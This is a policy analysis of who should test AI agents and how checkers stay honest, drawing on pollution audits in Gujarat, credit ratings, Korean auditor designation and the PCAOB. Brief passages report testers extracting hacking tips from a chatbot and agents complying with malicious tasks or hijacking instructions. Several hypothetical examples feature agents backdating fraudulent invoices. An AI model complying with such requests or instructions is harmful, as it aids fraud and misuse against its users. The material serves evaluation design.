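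The study describes how the nine regimes divide the work but doesn't assess which of them work best, and an industry may have public inspectors for historical reasons unrelated to good design. The study's estimate of where AI belongs is also very uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3, the industries' average ratings ran from 1.43 to 2.66, while AI's could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is similar to the rating for power-grid cybersecurity, and the top is higher than the rating for nuclear cybersecurity.

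### How many testers a government would need

Stein and colleagues also counted the public staff involved in auditing and rescaled the numbers to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

| Audited industry | Average rating | Public staff | Staff rescaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
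| Medical devices and software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

One paper concludes that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains critical and concentrated in a few firms. Evaluating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Most of the staff would probably be technical specialists, as in aviation and medical devices.

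These estimates are rough, as their authors acknowledge. The highest one scales 40 nuclear specialists up to more than a thousand. The count for company accounts can't include the PCAOB, which has more than 800 staff, so supervising private auditors may take more people than the table suggests. Rescaling by revenue is also doubtful, because testing a model takes about the same work whether it has a thousand customers or a million. It would raise the aviation figure to between 2,400 and 3,600 for the $100 billion industry in the earlier levy example. The estimates probably can't support anything more precise than "hundreds" of staff.

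### Britain's institute and access by consent

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and taxpayers provide its core funding. ABC News put its budget at about eight times the $10 million its American counterpart gets, or roughly $80 million a year. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October for research, testing and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

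Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has attracted top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, which weakens an obvious objection to building a larger institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of these recruits, a Harvard-educated computer scientist named Davies who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Early access to unreleased models and a public mission evidently make up for some of the pay gap. A body that tested how agents handle invoices might find it harder to recruit because the work sounds less interesting.

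Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies cope with slow hiring by keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contract terms agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. This would bring back some of the problems of private checking, because outside experts often consult for the industry. The public body would at least choose the experts and could exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

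Most of the institute's published work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and the persuasive power of chatbots. It also tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. According to The Star, the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and they share such findings with the companies to help them fix the problem.

Its closest test to the invoice case is AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that its researchers built with the security company Gray Swan. AgentHarm gives agents tools and asks them to carry out 110 malicious multi-step tasks, including fraud. The researchers found that leading models often complied without any trick to get around their safeguards. But the tasks are openly malicious, so they don't show how an agent handles an instruction that might be either fraud or clumsy bookkeeping.

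Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make developers give it access to their models, and that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Britain could legislate to require access, but that month Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

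If a developer refuses to provide its agent for conduct tests, a public tester can buy access like any other customer. This is only a partial solution, because the developer might close an account it recognized, and the tester would see the agent only after release. That is early enough to warn customers and suppliers, but it would be too late for a model that helps people make weapons.

### The American center

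The US center introduced earlier as CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year in federal funding. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had lacked a permanent head since its last director resigned. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, to write the center into law and authorize its funding. Developers work with the center voluntarily, so they too may refuse access.

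The center mainly tests capabilities and security. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. The data company Scale AI published it under a partnership with the center. Such partnerships let a small office do more, but Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Public bodies that rely on outside firms therefore need conflict-of-interest rules as much as an assignment fund does.

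The center has also tested how agents respond to improper instructions, though usually not instructions from their owners. In its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. A test like this could show whether the purchasing agent obeys a forged email, but not whether it obeys an improper instruction from its own finance manager.

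The center's recent record counts against the argument that public testing produces public results. Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing on leading models, and by November it had stopped (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The government also declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

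Some secrecy makes sense for tests that reveal how to misuse a model, but not for a count of the invoices an agent backdated. A statute could require publication of conduct results, with narrow exceptions, which would be a firmer guarantee than the habits of whoever runs the office.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can compel access. It is part of the European Commission, and the EU budget pays for it. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026, a developer that refuses has faced a fine of up to 3% of its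 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy specialists, and its duties go well beyond testing. To buy in some of the expertise it lacked, it issued a tender that year worth about €9 million for contractors to help assess risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The same four subjects dominate the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so the office, too, focuses mainly on dangerous capabilities. The tender also covered an interface for testing agents, which could in principle run tests with staged invoices as easily as tests with staged cyberattacks.

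Its legal power would be harder to extend that far. A systemic risk under the act has to affect the EU market significantly, and one agent's tendency to backdate documents might not qualify unless it was very widespread. A right of access also doesn't guarantee useful answers, since a developer can comply with a narrow request and volunteer nothing more. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies auditing aircraft, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity could get information on demand and had built up the expertise to know what to ask for.

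### Company money in public programs

Some developers already contribute to public programs voluntarily. AISI set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund outside research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. AISI runs the program, and a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI therefore decides how much to give but doesn't choose which researchers get the money, and it stated that its grant didn't influence how the project chose what to fund.

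This separation is reasonable for research grants. It would protect a testing budget less well, because the institute also tests OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could decline to renew its grant after a bad report.

Contributions in kind leave the donor with more control. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Officials may decide which projects get the credits, but they can spend them only on the donors' products. This matters less for a lab meant to detect biological threats than it would for a body that tests OpenAI or Anthropic. A tester that accepted such credits would be in much the same position as METR with its free tokens.

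Stein and colleagues recommend funding public institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. If the United States hired about 300 technical testers, three times as many as AISI reports having, at a similar cost per person, it would spend around $240 million a year, or about 70 cents per American. A 0.24% levy on the three hypothetical developers, with their combined revenue of $100 billion, could cover all of it instead. New York already charges developers for its new office, though not for testing.

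Keeping some public funding would let testing continue if a court blocked the levy or developers delayed paying. The conduct tests would probably need only a small part of the budget. At $200,000 each, the price of the purchasing-agent test, 100 tests would cost $20 million, twice the American center's current total funding.

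## Does the checker's report change when the checked party no longer chooses or pays?

The proposals for assigned checkers and public testers both rest on the assumption that checkers report more honestly when the developer can't choose or pay them. Researchers have tested that assumption on pollution audits, bond ratings and company accounts. The strongest evidence comes from factories in India, where auditors became far more truthful. Studies of company auditors in South Korea have had conflicting results.

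### A fee, a penalty and the cost of careful work

Suppose an agent passes its test only if it backdates fewer than 5% of fraudulent invoices, and an IVO finds that the manufacturer's purchasing agent backdates 8%. The IVO could shade its report, which means making it more favorable than the evidence, and write down 4%. Let F be the future profit the IVO gains by keeping the developer happy, p the chance that someone exposes the false figure, and L the IVO's loss if that happens. Shading pays when:

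F > pL

If the developer's future business is worth $250,000 in profit, and an honest report lowers the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, F is $100,000. If exposure would cost the IVO a license worth $1 million, and the chance of exposure is 5%, pL is $50,000, so the IVO does better by shading its report. Honest reporting would be the better choice if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

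If a fund assigns the IVO and pays it a fixed fee, F drops to about zero, and even a small risk of exposure deters shading. The developer could still offer a bribe or a consulting contract, but either would have to be worth more than $50,000.

As in the earlier lottery example, though, assigning checkers doesn't reward them for careful work. If a careless test saves the checker $40,000 and has a 2% chance of being exposed, at a loss of $1 million, the expected cost of carelessness is only $20,000.

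Backchecks are meant to solve this problem. If the fund repeats a random fifth of the tests, and each repeat has an even chance of exposing bad work, an IVO's risk of getting caught rises by about 10 percentage points. A careless IVO would now risk almost $120,000 to save $40,000, and a developer would have to offer about $145,000 to buy a false report.

With these invented numbers, backchecks would deter shading even if the developer still chose and paid the IVO, because $145,000 is more than the $100,000 it would gain. So in theory a regulator may not need to take the choice away from the developer if it can check the checkers often enough and punish them severely enough.

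### Shopping for a good rating

The failure of mortgage ratings in 2007 and 2008 led economists to build more detailed models of the same problem. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that posts a fee, studies an investment and shows the issuer the rating it proposes to give. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and it never wants to publish a bad one. The agency therefore inflates its rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. This is again the comparison between F and pL, where L is the future profit the agency would lose if investors caught it lying and ignored its ratings from then on.

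The model predicts more rating inflation during booms. More investors then take ratings at face value, so a good rating is worth more to the issuer, and fewer investments default, so a false rating is less likely to be discovered. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who studied collateralized debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) and found that 98.6% of the slices rated AAA between 1997 and 2007 failed to meet the agencies' own stated standard for AAA. They also cite He, Qian and Strahan, who found that mortgage securities sold by large issuers in 2004–2006 did worse than those sold by small issuers, as one would expect if agencies were more reluctant to upset their biggest clients.

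A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to find a favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues found that the market worked less well with two agencies than with one over a broad range of assumptions. This casts doubt on the expectation among supporters of IVOs that competition will improve the quality of checking.

Shopping for ratings can mislead people even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assumed in their model that agencies report truthfully, and showed that issuers have more to gain from shopping when the agencies' information is less precise. Suppose an agent deserves to fail, but an honest test has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that commissions three independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 27% chance of showing customers a pass. If each test has a 30% chance of passing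 the agent by mistake, that rises to 66%.

Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. Making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it, and publishing every rating an issuer commissions stops issuers from shopping for a favorable one. In the model, the two together produce the best outcome that the agencies' information allows.

However, this result assumes that the quality of the agencies' information is fixed. If better information costs more and an agency gets paid regardless, it would choose the cheapest method, which in the model is no better than a coin toss. Issuers would foresee this and stop buying ratings. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the agencies' methods as well. A fund that assigns AI checkers at a fixed fee would also give them little reason to do careful work, but it would have no buyers who could stop buying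 when quality fell.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The state's pollution regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements would.

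The researchers who carried out these interviews then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

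- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). This covered the average cost of a proper audit plus a small margin. Control plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. Half of these backchecks took place within 10 days of the audit.
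- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

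| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke-particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck smoke-particle readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Audit readings, all pollutants, that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors evidently made up readings in this range so that they would pass without attracting attention. At control plants, 59% of the backchecks were over the limit for smoke particles, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the backchecks would have clustered just below the limit too.

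The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the reforms applied, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. This is probably the most useful finding for designing a system of AI checkers, since it suggests that a regulator can get better reports from the checkers it already has.

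The plants in the treatment group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control group about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest audit.

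The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the estimated fall in false reports. It depends partly on several control plants with extremely high readings. The researchers thought these readings were genuine, but when they capped such readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, but the main results on false reporting held up when the researchers adjusted for this.

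### Which of the reforms mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if a central pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, or if the plants had paid auditors chosen by the regulator.

They argue that each reform depended on the others. Without backchecks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. Without a fee that covered the cost of measuring, even an independent auditor might have skipped the measurements. And if plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won more business, so backchecks alone would have been a weak incentive.

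Some of the data suggest that backchecks and bonuses had effects of their own. Pollution readings in the treatment group's audits rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also reported more accurately at control plants, which still chose and paid them. The researchers call this second result tentative, and neither result comes from random assignment. But both fit the simple model, in which a higher chance of exposure can improve reports even when the client has something to offer the auditor.

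Gujarat made the reforms permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed fee for their audits. The state evidently decided that plants could keep paying as long as they controlled neither the amount nor who received it. J-PAL gives no later figures on the auditors' accuracy. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for instance if the people doing backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

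The researchers estimated the extra cost of the reforms at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and tentatively put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A change in who paid for bond ratings gives better evidence about payment alone. Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's serves as a benchmark because any general change in the economy or in bond quality should have affected both agencies' ratings.

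Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, but afterward the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. The higher ratings lowered the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

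That pattern is hard to explain unless the source of payment mattered. It's less clear that the new ratings were worse. An issuer with a contract may give the agency more private information, and S&P's earlier ratings may simply have been too cautious. Agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change, which is some evidence for this view. Researchers can't have an engineering college take a second reading of an old bond rating, so they have to judge its accuracy from defaults, which are rare.

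AFSCME's warning that investors who pay for ratings have their own conflicts of interest also has some support. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors bias their ratings to favor the positions those clients hold. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a slanted rating. Customers who paid for conduct tests could bias them in the same way. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping has inflated ratings but argues that, contrary to what critics expect, ending issuer-pays would not be enough to make them accurate.

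### Auditors chosen by the regulator in South Korea

In South Korea, companies have paid for audits while someone else chose the auditor. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) report in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* that the country's institute of accountants assigned all company auditors until 1984. Critics thought those audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve, which is the weakness of fixed-fee assignment in the simple model. The government then let companies choose, and critics blamed poor audits on unrestricted competition.

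In 1991 the financial regulator began assigning auditors to companies it thought needed a stricter audit, such as those with very high debts or an unacceptable reason for changing auditors. It ranks audit firms mainly by size and companies by their assets, then pairs them in order. A company can hardly predict which auditor it will get.

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. The most common sign is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that a statistical model can't attribute to the company's ordinary business. Unusually large accruals of this kind may mean that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

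Yi and Kim (2009) found that discretionary accruals were significantly lower at companies with designated auditors. Bae and colleagues reproduced this result but found that it came from comparing designated companies with companies that the regulator had never designated. When they also compared designated companies with themselves in other years, discretionary accruals were larger in absolute terms under designation and auditors worked fewer hours, both of which suggest worse audits. The share of audits with a qualified or adverse opinion did not differ significantly, and tests of whether companies were nudging their profits just past a target gave mixed results.

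Comparing a company with itself is usually better than comparing a troubled company with a healthy one. But the regulator designates companies when something is wrong, and that trouble could also make their accruals unusual in those years. Bae and colleagues think that choosing problem companies should make a benefit from designation easier to find, since those companies have the most reason to pressure their auditors. That reasoning about pressure is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that the trouble affected the accounts directly.

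Designation also didn't remove the hope of future fees. It usually lasted only a year or two, after which the company was free to choose again, and about 53% of companies then kept the auditor the regulator had given them. An auditor that expected to be kept still had a reason to be agreeable. Bae and colleagues checked this by looking at designations of more than three years, when the regulator has to replace the auditor anyway, and found similar results.

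Experiments have produced more favorable evidence for designation. Bae and colleagues mention a laboratory study by Mayhew and Pike (2004) that reached the opposite conclusion to theirs. In another study, *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, Korean auditors considered a hypothetical company that might have to recognize a loss. The results suggested that designation could make auditors less tolerant of aggressive accounting and bring their judgments closer together, though the auditors didn't have to persuade a real client to recognize a loss.

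### Korea's wider scheme

The country introduced a broader system in 2019. A company chooses its auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses one for the next three. Because this "periodic designation" doesn't single out troubled companies, it should allow a fairer test, but researchers have come to different conclusions about it:

- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that periodic designation went with better reporting. Their main measure was how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year.
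- Mun, in *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality*, examined 980 observations from 2019 and 2020 and found no significant effect once the analysis took other characteristics of the companies into account.
- *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the scheme's first three years that used data from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average. It improved where the previous auditor had served for six years or more.

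The last of these findings could explain some of the disagreement. A new auditor has to learn the business, and the loss of knowledge may outweigh the gain in independence unless the old auditor had become too comfortable. If so, a study's average result will depend on how many long relationships it includes.

Another Korean study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, found that companies' audit quality declined after designation ended. The decline could mean that designated auditors had been doing better work, but some of it may just come from starting again with a new auditor, since companies that changed auditors because their designation had ended had about the same audit quality as companies that changed for other reasons.

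Korean companies make a similar argument about replacing auditors. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that the country's accounting association credited periodic designation with lower discretionary accruals and more corrections to companies' accounts. Companies replied that accruals had already fallen in the year before designation, when the old auditor knew a successor would soon see its work. On this view, forcing companies to change auditors would achieve as much as having the regulator choose the new auditor. The argument has some force, but a company that chooses its own next auditor can choose a lenient one.

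The association also found that audit fees and hours had gone up. That could mean designated auditors do more work, or that they can charge more because the client can't leave. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that companies complained designated auditors were inefficient and overly conservative. Developers would probably make the same complaint to a fund that assigned AI checkers, and they could be right. An assigned checker that fears a penalty for missing a fault, and gains nothing from passing a good agent, may well fail agents that refuse a little less often than it would like. The fund could guard against this by backchecking failures as well as passes.

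Korea has since moved toward rewarding good work. Asia Business Daily reports that mid-sized audit firms with top marks for quality will become eligible to audit large listed companies, which the regulator previously assigned only to the major firms. To audit one, a mid-sized firm will need 1.5 times the usual capacity to pay compensation if something goes wrong. In the simple model's terms, the regulator is adding a reward for effort and making sure the checker has enough to lose.

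### Should a checker earn more for finding faults?

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn against rewarding checkers' effort by paying them for each fault they find. They modeled Hadfield's regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when the ones that do well gain followers.

"Bounty incentives" pay a checker only when it catches unsafe behavior. Developers are likely to learn how much effort each checker makes and adjust their behavior to it. Suppose a new testing method costs a checker $40,000 and reliably catches agents that backdate invoices, and the government pays a $100,000 bounty for each one caught. Developers that know a checker uses the method will fix their agents before the test, so that checker finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses $40,000. Developers won't fix the agents they send to a checker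 without the method, but that checker misses the backdating and earns nothing either. Since it avoids the $40,000 loss, other checkers will copy it.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the checker unless it discovers that the checker missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. If the payment is $100,000, the good checker now makes $60,000 after paying for the method. The careless one makes $100,000, or nothing if the unsafe behavior it missed is discovered. Buying the method earns a checker more on average as long as the chance of discovery is above 40%.

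These figures are only an illustration, but they show how much the better scheme depends on someone finding the missed faults. With no backchecks and few public scandals, the careless checker would still win. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked similarly, paying auditors for matching the backchecks rather than for the amount of pollution they reported. The pooled fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues has a reserve for repeat tests, which could pay for finding missed faults if the administrator used it for random checks and not only when something had gone wrong.

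The recommendation comes from a theoretical model, not from observing real checkers. None of the studies of auditors and rating agencies compare AI evaluators that developers pay with evaluators they don't pay.

A foundation could test this fairly cheaply, for $1 million at $50,000 a team. It could hire 20 teams to test the same frozen copy of an agent on 500 fraudulent invoices each, telling a random half of the teams that the developer will choose who gets next year's contract and the other half that a lottery will. If the teams otherwise differed only by chance, the experiment would probably detect whether the first group shaded its results in the developer's favor by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. The foundation should really award the contract, because the teams would have to believe in it.

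### From smoke to software

The results from Gujarat should carry over best to clear-cut conduct that a checker can count, such as whether an agent enters the invoice with a false date of 30 December. Another checker can repeat that test, but the results won't match exactly because an agent may respond differently to the same request each time. If an agent backdates 8% of fraudulent invoices, two honest tests of 500 invoices each will usually differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. A backcheck would usually catch a checker that reported 3%, but it probably couldn't prove that a report of 6% was dishonest. The fund would have to average many backchecks of the same checker to expose a small but steady bias.

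A standard with a pass mark might also produce a cluster of results that only just pass. The fund would need backchecks, as in Gujarat, to learn whether checkers were inventing those results or developers were tuning their agents to pass narrowly.

A plant's equipment changes little between an audit and a backcheck 10 days later, but a developer can update an agent overnight. The fund would need to keep a copy of the version the first checker tested, or have both checkers test the agent on the same day. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run more cleanly that day. A developer could similarly supply a more cautious agent to an account it knew belonged to a checker. Checkers could avoid this by buying access under another name.

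The ambiguous version of the invoice request is harder to measure. Suppose the agent asks one question about the date and then complies. One honest grader might call that sensible and another negligent, and a backcheck can't distinguish shading from honest disagreement. The standards body could have several graders mark sample answers in advance and publish the results as a guide. It could also leave out the cases on which they disagree, but developers and customers probably care most about those cases.

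Judging whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate is more like auditing a Korean company than measuring smoke. The checker needs months to understand the system, much of the answer is a matter of judgment, and a second opinion may not settle who was right. There is only weak evidence that assigning the checker is enough to improve such work, and changing checkers often could make the work worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they first have to learn a client's books. A fund could assign safeguard checkers for longer than a year too, and give the invoice tests to a different checker every few months.

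## Do levy-funded and public bodies stay independent of payers and governments?

A fund that assigns checkers and repeats their tests needs a budget and a board, and whoever controls those could influence which checkers it picks and which faults it follows up. The PCAOB is a useful precedent because it has been funded by a levy for two decades. The companies that pay the levy, the audit firms it inspects, and the SEC, which controls its budget and appointments, all have reasons to pressure it, but the serious pressure so far has come from audit firms and the government.

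### Removing board members

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the PCAOB's members staggered five-year terms and let the SEC remove them only for good cause. In 2006 Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada audit firm that the board had inspected and criticized, sued the board together with an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the members' protection from removal, but left the rest of the scheme in place, including the fee. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It held that requiring the commissioners to have cause to remove board members as well gave the president too little control over people who enforce federal law.

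The SEC has since been able to dismiss members at will, and the board's leadership has changed with the party in the White House. The SEC appointed five new members in December 2017 and removed the chairman in June 2021. The next chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chairman.

JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that, in the latest change, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the accounting firm EY, became chair, and three other new members joined with terms ending in October of 2026, 2027 and 2029. The act still allows only two accountants on the board and still requires an accountant who chairs it to have been out of practice for five years. The fixed terms, however, protect members much less than Congress intended.

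### The stolen inspection plans

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained more lists through contacts at the board, including an employee who was hoping for a job at the firm. KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

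The levy couldn't have prevented this, because KPMG used job offers rather than threats to the board's funding. A body that tests AI agents would be at least as exposed. If an engineer took the body's 1,000 staged invoice requests to a developer, the developer could train its agent on them and get a perfect score. The body could write new requests shortly before each test, let few people see them, and bar testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. The waiting period would make hiring harder, since many good testers will eventually want to work for a developer.

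### The attempt to close the board and the 2026 budget

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision, without voting on its merits, after the Senate parliamentarian found that it broke the rules on what a budget bill may contain.

The SEC's yearly approval of the budget then proved more effective. In July 2025 Atkins announced that the SEC's review would cover board members' pay, the journalist Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025). That October, the board proposed cutting its members' salaries by 20%, CFO Brew (2026) reported. By the December vote, after the SEC had responded to the preliminary budget, the cuts had grown to 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members.

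| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Fee | $375.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | About $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | About $317,000 | −42% |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 | −5.4% |

The fee fell by much more than the budget, probably because the board had money left over from 2025. The board was already spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget allowed, so its 2026 budget was only about 4% below actual spending. The SEC itself had lost 15% of its staff since early 2025.

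Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, supported the cuts partly because the board has considerable power over audit firms, and the SEC's control of its budget is a check on that power and on excessive burdens for businesses. Atkins had voted against the board's budget in 2007 because of its high salaries, arguing that nobody else could restrain them if the SEC didn't. The statement argues that lower pay brings the board closer to the ethos of public service. Atkins also wanted a long-term strategic plan that would return the board to its core duties and reduce needless complexity in its rules.

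No board member voted against the budget, but two explained their votes in very different terms. Christina Ho, a departing member, wanted deeper cuts. In her *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, published by the PCAOB, she pointed out that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, although the board had underspent by more than 7% a year on average since 2018. She added that earlier increases had been justified partly by a rising rate of faulty audits, which had since fallen. Her point about underspending is strong, but the one about faulty audits is weaker because more inspections may have lowered the rate.

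Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner, worried about the opposite risk. In a statement on the PCAOB's website, Stein noted that the law calls for staff pay comparable to the private sector's, and warned that the board could lose talented people and struggle to attract good leaders, with damage that might not show for several years. Stein voted for the budget as the best available result within "the narrow shoals that have been laid out for us". The whole budget comes to about $5.40 for every $1 million of American shares, based on the $67 trillion market value Stein cited. Stein was among the members the SEC then replaced.

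### The board's direction since the cuts

The new board has been loosening some rules. In June 2026 it proposed rescinding parts of its 2024 quality control standards, including a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

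In November the board adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, a further 3.3% cut, together with the five-year strategic plan that Atkins had asked for. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. The budget still needed the SEC's approval, which would bring the total cut over two years to 12.4%.

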